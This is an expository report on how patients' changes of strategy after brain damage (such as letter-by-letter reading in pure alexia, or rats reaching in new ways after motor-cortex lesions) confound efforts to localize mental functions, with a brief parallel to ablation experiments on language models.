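# Strategy change after brain damage as a confound for localizing functions

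## How damage is used to locate a function

A lesion is damage to a particular part of the brain, usually from a stroke, a head injury, a tumour or surgery. Since Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke in the nineteenth century, neurologists have compared the abilities people lose after a lesion with where the lesion is, to work out which parts of the brain support speech, vision, memory and so on. Assigning a mental function to a particular part of the brain in this way is called localization.

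After brain damage, some people give the right answers using a different method than before, a change called strategy substitution. Researchers who miss this change may conclude that the damaged region played no part in the task, or may attribute its function to another region. The best-studied case is pure alexia, a loss of fluent reading in people who can still write and speak.

Two adults can work out six times seven in different ways. One remembers 42 from the multiplication table. The other has forgotten the table and adds up six sevens, which takes a few seconds longer. Anyone who sees only their written answers cannot tell them apart. If the first adult then has a stroke, loses the table and starts adding, the answers will still be right even though the process that used to produce them is gone.

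### From deficits to dissociations

Researchers who work with animals can choose which part of the brain to remove or silence, a method called ablation, and see what changes. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes two results that the psychologist Karl Lashley reported from rats in 1930. Rats lost a learned habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to the area striata, the main visual region of the cortex. But a lesion anywhere in the cortex disturbed a complex maze habit if it destroyed more than 15 per cent of the cortex, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as half. So a deficit may depend on where the lesion is, or merely on how much tissue is lost and how hard the task is.

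Hans-Lukas Teuber took up this problem in 1955. Lesions of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same subjects can still tell things apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation, meaning that one task suffers and another does not. Teuber pointed out that this does not prove the temporal lobes serve sight and have no part in touch, because sight might just be more vulnerable than touch. He therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails the visual task and passes the tactile one, while a second patient, with a lesion somewhere else, does the reverse. If the visual task were only more vulnerable, we would not expect to find the second patient.

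Teuber described double dissociation as what one needs for "conclusive proof", but few would now go that far. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation can always overturn it. Chater and Ganis (1991) concluded that a double dissociation implies little about the structure of the underlying system. Still, the reasoning seems to have worked in some cases. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes JB, a patient with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech sounds, and finds that the separation between mental functions matched a separation in the anatomy.

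Half of the evidence in a double dissociation comes from the tasks that patients still do well. Patient B's success on the visual task is the reason for thinking that patient B's lesion lies outside the area for visual discrimination. If patient B now does the task by some other means, that success is no longer evidence about where the area lies.

### The premises

Written out, the step from a patient's score to a region's function needs four premises:

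1. The patient was typical before the damage.
2. Damage removes processes and adds none.
3. The processes that remain work as they did before.
4. The test score measures the process of interest.

The premise that patients started out typical is usually called *universality*. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo’s error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, show how it can fail. When people mark the middle of a line, most err slightly to the left. In one study they review, three healthy people erred to the right. A tract linking the frontal and parietal lobes was larger in their left hemisphere, whereas leftward errors went with a larger tract in the right. Rightward errors are also typical of patients who neglect one side of space after right-hemisphere damage, so a clinician who first tested one of those three people after a stroke could easily attribute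 the errors to the stroke.

The second premise is *subtractivity*, a term that goes back to Eleanor Saffran in 1982. Max Coltheart later explained it using psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind, saying that damage can delete or impair boxes and arrows but cannot add new ones. The term *transparency* comes from Alfonso Caramazza's papers of 1984 and 1986, in which he held that a patient's cognitive system is fundamentally a normal one with a "local" modification. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017), follow Coltheart in treating the two words as synonyms. This report uses subtractivity for the claim that damage adds nothing and transparency for the claim that the surviving processes work as before, because a change of strategy affects the two claims differently. Farah, in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive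 brain* (1994), criticised the transparency claim under the name "locality".

The last premise gets less discussion than the others and fails more easily. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, observe that an examiner who looks only at errors might find nothing wrong with a patient who takes ten times longer than normal to respond.

The philosopher Clark Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, turned assumptions of this kind into a small formal system. In it, the normal mind is a directed graph, which is a set of points connected by arrows, and all normal people have the same graph. Some points are inputs, such as a written sum, some are responses, and those in between are processes that nobody observes directly. A damaged mind is a subgraph, meaning the same graph with points or arrows removed. Each response has the value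 1 if it is normal and 0 if it is not. If any path that normally runs from the relevant inputs to a response is missing, the response is 0.

That rule excludes the case of the two adults. Glymour acknowledged that some capacities have alternative pathways, either of which is enough, but he set them aside because he wanted to prove what lesion data cannot settle, and any limit that holds without such pathways also holds for the harder problem that includes them. He also set aside response times, because neuropsychology had made comparatively little use of them.

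A person can get from "six times seven" to "42" by two alternative pathways, recall and addition. Under Glymour's rule, a patient who loses recall gets the answer wrong. Under the other rule he mentions, one intact pathway is enough, so a patient who loses only recall or only addition still gets the answer right, and only a patient who loses both gets it wrong. Under this second rule, a researcher who had only right and wrong answers from patients with a single lesion would find no process that multiplication depends on.

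### What a change of strategy breaks

Strategy change is compatible with subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes components of the mind but adds none. As Davies notes, a patient may perform normally by using intact components in a new way. For example, an adult who multiplies by adding up sevens after a stroke could already add before it. *The neural bases of resilient semantic system* reports a parallel in brain activity. Stimulation that disrupted a region in the left temporal lobe strengthened its connection with the matching region on the right while people processed meanings, and making the task harder for healthy people had the same effect. Some apparent responses to damage may therefore also occur in a healthy brain whenever a task gets difficult.

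Universality usually holds too, though it can be hard to check. An adult who never learned the multiplication table and had always added instead would give the same answers after a stroke as one who switched to adding after it. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* raises the possibility that healthy people differ more in how they do a given task than researchers suppose. Without records from before the damage, or a good guess about what most people do, a tester cannot tell a new strategy from an old one.

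The premise of transparency holds in a narrow sense, because addition still works as it did before the damage. However, its role in the task has changed, since it now supplies an answer that recall used to supply. The premise that the score measures the process of interest fails, because the tester meant to measure recall but measured addition instead.

Kosslyn and Intriligator describe a patient, RV, who may have switched in this way without choosing to. RV had a lesion in the left frontal lobe, and a scan showed low metabolism in a large area at the back and underside of the left hemisphere, a region that encodes shape. The experimenters made shapes by filling in cells of a four-by-five grid. Unlike healthy controls, RV took longer with more complex shapes, both when judging whether two shapes matched and when deciding whether an X lay on or off a shape. The effect of complexity disappeared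 when the experimenters removed the grid lines.

Kosslyn and Intriligator propose that RV was encoding each shape as a list of filled locations, using intact spatial machinery in the parietal lobes. More filled cells make a longer list, which takes more time. In healthy people this process is too slow to affect the response, because ordinary shape encoding finishes first. On their account, the damage had slowed RV's ordinary encoding enough for the spatial process to finish first. A tester who relied on subtractivity and transparency might instead say that RV had lost part of a process for encoding lines and corners, and that the grid lines overloaded what was left. But removing the lines did not make RV faster overall at matching shapes. Scattering random marks over shapes without a grid also did not bring back the complexity effect, although the marks should have overloaded the process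 too. Kosslyn and Intriligator grant that other accounts are possible, but theirs explains why the grid mattered and the random marks did not, and it needs no process that a healthy brain lacks.

### Two errors

Suppose region X stores the multiplication table and region Y does addition. If people with damage to X multiply by repeated addition instead, a researcher who counts only right answers will find nothing wrong and conclude that multiplication does not need X. This is the first error, calling a needed region unnecessary. It is a real risk with patients such as CG, the subject of *A Lesion-Proof Brain?*, who kept a wide range of abilities after a stroke destroyed a great deal of brain tissue. The study had no functional imaging, and good scores alone cannot show whether CG never needed the lost tissue for these tests or now does them another way.

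The second error is to place the function of X in Y, the region that runs the substitute. A researcher might do this after scanning the same patients and seeing more activity in Y than healthy people show. Fischer-Baum and Campana review why such a scan is weak evidence that the function has moved. The function may have moved to Y, but the patient may instead be relying on a pathway that existed before the damage. The extra activity could even come from a process that interferes with performance. In one study of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, disrupting active areas in the undamaged hemisphere made patients better at producing language.

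A second stroke gives stronger evidence. Patients who have one in the opposite hemisphere can lose what they had recovered, which suggests that the tissue there was supporting the recovered ability. The loss still does not show which process the tissue was running. If our patient loses Y and can no longer multiply, Y was necessary for the patient's multiplication, even though it never contained the multiplication table.

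Fischer-Baum and Campana are mainly concerned with a related problem, in which another region takes over the function that X used to perform. Takeover can also make X look dispensable, but it moves the same process to a new place, whereas strategy substitution uses a different process. They see no difficulty for localization when no function has moved and patients just rely more on a second pathway, apart from the need for statistics that handle several regions at once. This seems too generous, because it holds only if the test registers the loss of the first pathway. If the second pathway brings the score back to normal, there is no deficit to locate, and in studies that pool many patients the missing deficits weaken the evidence for X's role.

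### What Caramazza and Shallice allowed

Neither of the method's best-known defenders thought that a patient's mind was simply a normal one with a part missing. Caramazza warned in 1984 that the remaining components might reorganise so that the processes behind an ability worked differently. A patient's performance would then have no transparent relation to the normal system and would be irrelevant to understanding it. By 1992, as Kosslyn and Intriligator quote him, he was saying much the same about damage that creates "new functions". He assumed that damage does not create a new architecture, but at least on Davies's reading, this still allows workarounds built from old parts. He defended the assumption on practical grounds, arguing that it is justified if studies of patients continue to produce insight into normal minds.

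Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, counted reorganisation of function, individual differences that predate the damage, and differences in task difficulty among the artefacts that can mislead an inference from a single patient. Compensatory strategies fit most naturally under reorganisation. His remedy was to rely on "classical" dissociations, where the patient is normal on one task and clearly impaired on another, and "strong" ones, where the patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one. This guards well against differences in difficulty but less well against compensation, since a patient who compensates fully on one task and not at all on another will show a classical dissociation.

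Shallice also argued that findings from patients agree so well with findings from healthy people that the artefacts are probably not critical. This is a fair reply for research on the structure of the mind, which was Caramazza's chief interest. He was little concerned with where in the brain a process sits, so he could use data from a patient who recombined old processes, provided the researcher worked out which ones were in use. Recombination is a bigger problem for mapping the brain, because the researcher must establish which tissue ran which process, and when.

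### Lesions in language models

Researchers also damage artificial networks. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* discusses models of brain disease in which the modeller cuts connections to imitate one illness and adds noise to their strengths to imitate another. A language model is a much larger network that has learned to predict text. It produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in one forward pass, a single run through its layers from input to output. To ablate a component, researchers switch it off, for example by replacing a layer's output with zeros, and check which answers change. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and later passes can use the results written there. Unlike a neurologist, the experimenter can compare the damaged model with the undamaged one, and switching off a component adds no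 new ones. It is still an open question whether the surviving components keep their old roles and whether a right answer still measures the process the experimenter had in mind. A model that used to calculate six times seven in a single pass might, after an ablation, write down six sevens and add them up, and the number of correct answers would not fall.

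## What counts as a change of strategy

Strategy substitution means reaching the same result after brain damage by a different sequence of mental or physical steps. For example, a patient might work out a product by adding instead of recalling it from the multiplication table. But a patient may also do well because the damage spared the original process, because that process recovered, or because other tissue now carries it out. These possibilities differ in whether the patient uses the same steps as before the damage and whether the same tissue carries them out.

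*Reversible Disturbances of Function Following Cortical Insult* (Forgays, 1950) gives the example of someone who turns a screwdriver with the right hand and then suffers damage to the part of the left motor cortex that controls that hand. If other brain tissue comes to control the same muscle contractions, the person is carrying out the same steps with different tissue. If the person uses other muscles or switches to the left hand, the steps are different.

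| Steps | Tissue | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Spared function, or restitution | A weak hand regains its old grip once the swelling around a stroke goes down |
| Same | Different | Takeover | Undamaged tissue comes to control the same hand muscles in the same way |
| Different | Same | Strategy substitution | A person who is blind on one side looks further towards that side, so that objects fall within the intact half of the visual field |
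| Different | Different | Strategy substitution | A person whose right hand is weak turns the screwdriver with the left |

A spared function continues to work after the damage, whereas in restitution the original process fails for a time and then returns. Because a lesion permanently destroys some tissue, "same tissue" can only mean surviving tissue that already carried out the process before the damage.

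The half-blind person in the table resembles patients whom Forgays describes, with damage to the visual cortex of one hemisphere. On standard tests they were blind in half of the visual field, yet they reported seeing in all directions, most clearly at the centre. This is probably partly because they shifted their gaze, so that images of objects that would have fallen on the blind side fell on a healthy part of the retina instead. Neurologists call this new centre of best vision a pseudofovea. The cortex that analyses the objects was already used for seeing, and only the direction of gaze is new. A brain scan of such a patient might therefore show activity in the usual places even though the method has changed.

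### Takeover by other tissue

Takeover, which older writers called vicarious functioning, is hard to demonstrate. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig reported that dogs recovered from paralysis after losing the motor cortex on one side. They assumed that the motor cortex on the other side had taken over, but when they removed that too, the original paralysis did not return. Karl Lashley got a similar result in 1922 with rats that had relearned to tell light from dark after losing their main visual cortex. He removed the remaining areas of cortex, a different area in different rats, and no rat lost the habit. Forgays, who reviews these experiments, points out that structures beneath the cortex could still have taken over.

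Experiments on monkeys gave conflicting results. Bucy and Fulton found that monkeys recovered from paralysis if the premotor area, just in front of the motor area, was intact, but not if both areas were gone. Denny-Brown and Botterell later removed the premotor area some time after the motor area and saw no further loss of movement. Even a clear loss would not have shown whether the monkeys had been moving the same way as before the first operation, and the same is true of a loss after a patient's second stroke.

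Researchers also disagree about how takeover would work. *How deep is your recovery?* (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the conventional view that surviving neurons grow new connections after a stroke with the view that they only strengthen existing ones. If the second view is right, takeover may be a matter of degree, because the tissue that takes over already had a weak link to the task.

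### Degeneracy

Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can each produce the same result. It is a feature of how a brain is organised and can be present without any injury, whereas strategy substitution is a change that follows an injury. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand and so can still do after injuring one. The paper distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy, which is an inefficient use of the available parts, such as lifting the cup with both hands when one is enough.

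Degeneracy makes strategy substitution possible, but the alternative parts may work in the same way. If two patches of tissue run the same steps and one is lost, the other takes over. The parts might instead run different steps, as in reading aloud. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* explains that people can read a familiar word either by recognising it whole or by applying rules that turn spelling into sound. How much a person relies on each method depends partly on teaching and practice.

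Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why researchers easily miss this kind of organisation. If two systems are each enough for a task and both are active, a scan of healthy people cannot show that either would be enough alone. Patients do not reveal it either, because someone who has lost only one of the systems may perform normally. Glymour's alternative pathways can stay hidden for the same reason.

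Price and Friston propose alternating between lesion studies and scans, using both healthy people and patients. For multiplication, a researcher might find two regions active in healthy people, then scan patients who have lost one and can still multiply. The researcher would then look for patients who have lost both. If only patients who have lost both fail, each region was probably enough by itself. To learn whether the two regions do the same thing, the researcher would still need to test which steps patients use to multiply.

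A difference between brain scans can suggest a difference in strategy but does not prove one. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites a comparison of native Chinese and native English speakers doing simple sums. Both groups saw the same numerals and did equally well, but one group showed activity around the language areas of the left hemisphere and the other in visual and premotor regions. The groups may have been calculating in different ways.

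According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers once hoped that lesions would reveal which regions are necessary for a task and scans would reveal which are sufficient. Degeneracy undermined that hope, and some concluded that there may be no necessary and sufficient area for any behaviour. This is less damaging to localization than it sounds, because a region that stores the multiplication table, for example, may be necessary for multiplying from memory even if people can multiply without it.

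### Detours, systems and goals

Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who studied soldiers with brain injuries, was the main early advocate of substitution. According to Forgays, Goldstein believed that an ability truly returns only if the brain tissue supporting it recovers, and that it then returns without training. More often, he thought, patients slowly learn a less direct method to replace the lost ability, using the parts of the brain that ordinarily support that method.

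Some of Goldstein's patients with aphasia regained the use of words after months of practice. He thought the right hemisphere had probably learned "an entirely new activity", which would mean different steps in different tissue. He denied that the damaged speech area had improved or that the right hemisphere had taken over something it used to share. He observed that such patients never spoke as promptly as before. Slow speech on its own is weak evidence of a new method, because the old method running badly could also produce it. Slow learning is not a reliable mark of substitution either, since patients are reported to form a pseudofovea immediately.

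Goldstein also distinguished the direct effects of damage from indirect ones, which come from the whole person's reaction to the change. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* describes the two as so mixed that they can hardly be separated. If that were always true, localizing functions from lesions would be nearly hopeless. But the claim is more plausible for a patient's life as a whole than for a single laboratory task, where an experimenter can vary one thing at a time.

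The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria held that an ability such as writing depends on a functional system of many brain regions, each contributing something different. After damage, he thought, training can rebuild the system by giving the missing job to another part. He compared this to breathing. If the diaphragm fails, the muscles between the ribs do more of the work, and if they fail too, an animal may swallow air.

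*The Clinical Implications of Neurophysiological Concepts* reports that Laurence and Stein pointed out an ambiguity in the word "function" in 1978. Writers sometimes use it for an end, such as eating, and sometimes for the means to an end, such as pulling with the muscles of the upper arm and shoulder, and most do not make clear which they intend. A goal that people can reach by several means need not have a single location. The same chapter adds that locating a means is not much use either, since it shows only that some process exists and is available. This seems too dismissive. The claim that one region stores multiplication facts and another adds numbers is about means, and we can use it to predict which patients will have to count.

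The ambiguity also affects what counts as "the same steps". Caronni and colleagues describe a stroke patient who moves a glass with the unaffected arm. The patient has recovered if the task is to move the glass, but is compensating if the task is to move it with the affected arm. Any two movements differ if described in enough detail, and all successful movements are the same if described coarsely enough. A researcher can avoid both extremes by describing the steps in as much detail as the claim about the brain requires. If the claim is that a region stores the multiplication table, it matters whether the patient recalls the answer or adds, but not whether the patient whispers while adding.

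### Rats that reach in a new way

Changes of strategy are easiest to see in movement, which can be filmed. In 1991 Ian Whishaw and colleagues filmed rats that still obtained food after motor cortex damage by changing how they moved the body and limb. *Loss of the innate cortical engram for action patterns* (2000) followed how such rats improve. At first they had extreme difficulty reaching. Over the two weeks after surgery they became much more successful, but they used compensatory movements, and their normal movements did not return.

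In *Motor improvements after focal cortical ischemia in adult rats* (2005), experimenters trained rats to reach for food pellets and then used light to trigger a blood clot in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. Over three weeks of testing, the rats succeeded as often as they had before the lesion, but the way they moved the forelimb had changed permanently. A test of skilled walking gave similar results. Anyone who had counted only pellets would have concluded that reaching does not need this part of the cortex. Comparing large lesions with small ones would not have exposed the mistake, because success was unrelated to lesion size.

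The rats in *Automated Assessment of Endpoint and Kinematic Features of Skilled Reaching in Rats* (Nica, Deprez and colleagues, 2018) did much worse. The researchers offered each pellet only once and used a computer program to track the paw from above. After a large lesion of the motor cortex, the success rate fell from 59.6 per cent to 13.9 per cent, and the rate of missing the pellet rose from 7.2 per cent to 50.2 per cent. Three rats are too few to show much about how often compensation fails, but the results do show that the same kind of lesion can look harmless in one experiment and severe in another. Differences in lesion size, test rules and time since surgery could all contribute.

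An unusual movement is not always a new strategy. In *Limits on recovery in the corticospinal tract of the rat*, Piecharka, Kleim and Whishaw (2005) cut part of the main pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. The rats still got their food, but they were worse at aiming the paw, turning it palm upwards and letting go of the pellet. A rat that turns its paw poorly may be making the old movement badly, whereas one that rolls its whole body to bring the paw round has added a step. A single score for how normal the reach looks would not distinguish between these two changes.

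Rats with spinal injuries can switch completely to a different way of swimming. Healthy rats swim by kicking with their hindlimbs and use their forelimbs only to steer and avoid obstacles. *Functional testing in animal models of spinal cord injury* describes how rats with paralysed hindlimbs propel themselves with their forelimbs instead. Timing these rats would show that they can still cross the tank, but not that they now use different limbs to do it.

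### Recovery and compensation after stroke

Therapists who treat stroke patients face the same problem. In 2009 Levin, Kleim and Wolf tried to standardise the terms by defining recovery and compensation separately at three levels. Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues (2024) summarise the scheme in *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*. At the level of neurons, compensation means that other brain regions take over the functions of the damaged ones. At the level of body movement it means using an alternative movement pattern, and at the level of everyday activities it means using a different limb.

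"Compensation" is therefore a broader term than "strategy substitution". At the level of neurons, compensation means takeover, in which other tissue does the work of the damaged tissue, and the patient may still do the task by the same steps. If a patient's arm moves exactly as before but different tissue controls it, the patient has compensated at the level of neurons and recovered at the level of movement.

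Levin, Kleim and Wolf say recovery requires doing the task "in the same manner as healthy controls". The Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, a group of specialists, compares patients with how they themselves moved before the injury. The two standards conflict for anyone who moved unusually before the stroke, which is another instance of the universality problem. Murphy and Corbett (2009), in *Plasticity during stroke recovery*, also define recovery as the return of the exact patterns present before the stroke. They add that researchers rarely observe this, and that most tests on animals and people measure only performance.

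Caronni and colleagues find the strict standard nearly impossible to verify and propose asking how far down the motor system a recovery extends. They divide the system into six levels, from neurons up to behaviour, and count a variable as recovered at its own level if it returns to the normal range. Many stroke patients reach for a glass by leaning the trunk forward and hardly extending the arm. The hand's movement has recovered because it arrives where it should, but at the level of the joints the trunk is compensating for the arm. Similarly, a person with Parkinson's disease may walk faster by taking more steps per minute while each step stays as short as before.

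Caronni and colleagues argue that, at the deepest level, recovery is always a form of compensation, because lost neurons do not grow back in significant numbers and the surviving neurons have to adapt. If so, restitution in the strict sense happens mostly in the early period, when swelling goes down and undamaged areas that had stopped working start again. Their scheme suits a clinic, where eating unaided is a real gain for a patient. In a lesion study, though, researchers also need to ask whether the process that the damaged region supposedly ran has recovered.

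Sauerzopf and colleagues note that two standard measures of arm function after stroke record whether patients complete a task and not how they move, so these tests give little help in detecting a change of strategy. They asked 22 experienced therapists to watch videos of seven stroke patients drinking from a glass and to rate the amount of compensation in each part of the body from 0 to 100. The therapists agreed well about reaching, drinking and returning the hand, moderately about carrying the glass, and poorly about how smoothly the patients moved and how well their joints worked together. The estimates were so uncertain that the researchers advised against using therapists' ratings alone to train software to detect compensation.

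A change in the brain does not by itself show whether a patient has changed strategy, so studies also need to record the movement. *Robot‑Assisted Upper‑Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* warns that, without measures of movement quality, a neural change after therapy could reflect a return of the original control of movement, a compensatory strategy or only the effects of training.

### Hard cases

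Suppose a patient used to recognise most words whole and sound out a few, and now sounds out nearly all of them. Sounding out is an old method, and it may work exactly as it did before the damage. It is a spared function for words the patient always sounded out, but it is strategy substitution for words the patient used to recognise whole, because the steps for reading those words have changed. A total score covers both kinds of word, so a researcher may need to look at performance word by word.

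By this definition, a change of strategy does not have to be planned. Many patients with a pseudofovea do not know that they have lost part of their vision, so they can hardly have decided to work around the loss. The same may be true of Kosslyn and Intriligator's patient RV. Both cases count as strategy substitution because the patients now use different steps to produce the result. Asking patients how they do a task can suggest what to test, but a patient who reports nothing unusual may still have switched strategies.

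Practice can also make a change hard to classify. An adult who adds up sevens every day may become very quick at it, but this is still strategy substitution as long as they are adding, however effortless it feels. After enough repetition, the adult may remember the answer, 42, without adding. The steps are then the same as before the stroke, so this is no longer strategy substitution. It is closer to restitution if the new memory relies on surviving parts of the original region, and it is takeover if the memory relies on another region.

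Roger Sperry's experiments on monkeys, which Forgays describes, show a sequence of this kind, although Sperry did not damage the brain. He crossed the nerves to opposing arm muscles, so the arm moved the wrong way. In their cages, the monkeys soon replaced the reversed movements with others that worked. After a few months, the reversed movements appeared only in special tests that ruled out the substitutes, so someone who watched the monkeys only in their cages could have thought the problem was solved. Eventually the monkeys learned to bend and straighten the elbow correctly using the muscles whose nerves had been crossed.

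The substitute can also affect the original process. *Motor compensation and its effects on neural reorganization after stroke* (2017) argues that compensatory movements can be a dominant influence on how surviving brain tissue reorganizes, with mixed effects on what patients can do. Caronni and colleagues cite evidence that relying on the good arm can hinder recovery of the weak one. A patient tested a week after a stroke and again a year later may therefore belong in a different row of the table each time, even if the score is the same.

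## Letter-by-letter reading in pure alexia

In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could still write after a stroke but could no longer read, even his own handwriting. Dejerine called the condition pure word blindness, and neurologists now call it pure alexia. The usual cause is damage to the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere, or to the fibres that connect it with the rest of the brain. In healthy people this region supports rapid word recognition, and it contains a patch called the visual word form area.

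Some patients with pure alexia cannot read at all, but many can still identify single letters and work out a word from its letters in sequence, which is called letter-by-letter reading. Neuropsychologists have disagreed for decades about how much this method differs from normal reading, although it looks like strategy substitution. If patients are using a different method, we can learn little from their correct answers about what the damaged region used to do, but if they are using the old method with a weaker signal, their slowness shows what happens to that method when the region fails.

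### How a patient reads a word

Bormann, Wolfer and colleagues (2014), in *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect in Pure Alexia*, tested four German patients, DH, DN, MR and SE. Each wrote at least 67 of 75 dictated words correctly, but the patients took several seconds to read each of the same words. DN worked the words out aloud, producing fragments such as "cata" and "catal" before arriving at "catalogue". The other three usually sat in silence, in one case for eight and a half seconds, and then said the whole word. They reported having to go through the letters individually.

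The patient typically starts at the left end of the word and identifies one letter at a time, sometimes saying its name or sound, while keeping the earlier letters in mind. The eyes often go back a letter or two. When the patient has identified enough letters, the word comes to mind, much as it does for anyone who hears a word spelled aloud. Patients can stop too early or get the last letters wrong. DH read the German word "Held" (hero) as "Helm" (helmet), and "Konzert" as "Konzept".

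Readers take in print during fixations, the pauses between the eyes' jumps (saccades). In the German eye-tracking study, healthy people made 2.7 fixations on a word of about five letters, whereas the patients made more than 11, or roughly two per letter.

More than 90 per cent of patients with pure alexia have lost some of the right half of their visual field, which is where the rest of a word lies when they look at its beginning. This loss makes reading harder, but it does not make people read letter by letter. Bormann and colleagues asked nine healthy people to read while a white mask, which moved with their eyes, hid some or all of what lay to the right. The mask slowed them from 0.9 to 1.6 seconds per word, but the patients took 4.9 seconds on average. The masked readers took no longer over six-letter words than over four-letter words. The patients took between 0.35 and 3.4 seconds longer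 over the six-letter words, although the increase was statistically reliable in only two of them. *About the role of visual field defects in pure alexia* (2009) compared six patients with pure alexia to six others whose reading problems came from a similar loss of vision, and found that the patients with pure alexia made at least one fixation per letter.

### The word-length effect

The word-length effect is the extra time a person needs to read a word for each additional letter. Researchers usually measure it by fitting a straight line, T = a + bn, to reading times, where n is the number of letters, a is a fixed starting time and b is the word-length effect. In healthy adults, b is usually between 5 and 50 milliseconds (ms) and sometimes indistinguishable from zero. In patients, it is often between one and three seconds.

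The table combines the four German patients with DM and PC, two patients studied in Canada for *The eye movements of pure alexic patients during reading and nonreading tasks* (Behrmann, Shomstein and colleagues, 2001). All six read aloud words of three, five and seven letters.

| Reader | Three letters | Seven letters | Extra time per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five healthy Germans | 0.4 to 0.5 s | 0.4 to 0.6 s | −2 to 18 ms |
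| SE | 1.9 s | 3.3 s | 343 ms |
| MR | 3.6 s | 6.1 s | 644 ms |
| DM | 2.3 s | 5.1 s | 711 ms |
| PC | 3.9 s | 7.6 s | 943 ms |
| DH | 5.6 s | 9.7 s | 1,007 ms |
| DN | 2.3 s | 8.3 s | 1,503 ms |

Patients differ both in how long they take to read short words and in how much time each further letter adds. DM and DN were equally fast on three-letter words, but DN needed twice as much time for each further letter. Other patients have been far slower. Behrmann, Black and Bub (1990), in *The Evolution of Pure Alexia*, cite reading times from two earlier studies of up to 16.9 seconds for words of three or four letters and up to 47.5 seconds for words of seven or eight.

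Slow reading can still be accurate. In one of the German experiments, DH read 110 words without error but took almost six seconds per word. An examiner who counted only errors would have missed the problem, as Kosslyn and Intriligator warned.

Some specialists also use the word-length effect in diagnosis, identifying pure alexia only when the effect exceeds 160 ms per letter, because people who have lost half of their visual field but do not have pure alexia show a smaller effect. The cut-off does not show what patients do differently, and seven-year-olds who are learning to read normally also exceed it, at about 200 ms per letter.

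### Spelling in place of recognition

On the oldest view, letter-by-letter reading replaces a process that the damage has removed or cut off. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed in 1980 that readers have a store of visual word forms, descriptions of how familiar words are spelled. Damage to the store makes a familiar word look no more familiar than a made-up one. The patient then has to name the letters and pass the names to the mechanism that people use to understand words spelled aloud. If this is right, whether a word is common or refers to something concrete should not affect patients' reading, and they should not know what a word means until they have worked through its letters.

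Karalyn Patterson and Janice Kay argued in 1982 that their patient still had the store of word forms and could still identify letters. They thought the patient had lost the ability to send all the letters of a word to the store at once. This is close to Dejerine's explanation that the lesion had disconnected vision from language. Cathy Price and Glyn Humphreys argued in 1992 that patients with different underlying deficits may arrive at the same compensatory strategy.

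Letter-by-letter reading is compatible with several conclusions about the brain. According to Warrington and Shallice, the patient has lost a store of spellings, while according to Patterson and Kay, the store survives but access to it is limited. The damaged tissue might therefore have held the spellings or only passed letters on to the store. The word-length effect cannot distinguish between these accounts, because a patient who has to spell out words will be slower on long ones in either case.

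Many patients with pure alexia name the letters of a word aloud one after another, and those who read silently often say that they go letter by letter. Both observations suggest a serial strategy. In a 2005 experiment, Keith Rayner and Rebecca Johnson let healthy people see only one letter at each fixation, and the participants' eye movements came to resemble those of a letter-by-letter reader. Rayner and Johnson concluded that such patients take in letters serially, at least at the first stage of reading.

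To measure the strategy directly, Bormann and colleagues counted how often the eyes jumped to the very next letter. In their second experiment, this happened in 37 per cent of the patients' saccades and 17 per cent of those made by healthy people reading with a mask. They took this as evidence of a serial strategy that losing half the visual field cannot produce. But in the first experiment, healthy people reading without a mask also made 33 per cent of their saccades to the next letter, so the proportion alone does not distinguish a patient from a fluent reader. The number of fixations distinguishes them much better, but it reflects how hard the patients are working rather than whether their method is new.

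### Ordinary reading with a weaker signal

A word's familiarity and meaning often affect how patients read it before they reach the end of the word. This should not happen if patients simply spell words out until they recognise them, as Warrington and Shallice supposed. DM and PC made more fixations on long words than on short ones, and the increase was greater for rare words and for words that are hard to picture. Ralph Radach's group found that another patient, FH, took an average of 7.4 seconds to read a concrete word and 10.7 seconds to read an abstract one.

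Marlene Behrmann, David Plaut and James Nelson offered an explanation in 1998, after reviewing earlier cases and testing seven patients of their own. They started from an interactive model of normal reading, in which letters activate the words that contain them and those words send activation back to the letters. If damage leaves the letters of "table" only faintly active, they can still activate the stored word "table", which sends some activation back and makes its letters easier to identify. A common word sends back more activation than a rare one. This feedback contributes more to reading longer words, so the difference between common and rare words grows with length.

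On this account, the patients also look at a word several times, as does anyone who finds reading hard. When print is poor, healthy readers take in fewer letters at a glance, pause for longer and go back more often. Behrmann and colleagues found the same changes when DM and PC read text. When the two patients searched for a letter among other letters, which does not require reading, their eye movements were like those of healthy people. This argues against a general problem with moving the eyes. The changes during reading also count against the idea that the trouble begins only after the patient has taken in the spelling normally, because eye movements during reading should then be normal.

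Even if patients are only using an old habit more, they have changed strategy for words they once took in at a glance. But this change requires no new component, and patients still rely partly on the old route. Plaut (1998), in *A Connectionist Approach to Word Reading and Acquired Dyslexia*, built a network that can fixate a word again when it has trouble reading it, which allows a direct test of whether damage alone can produce such a shift.

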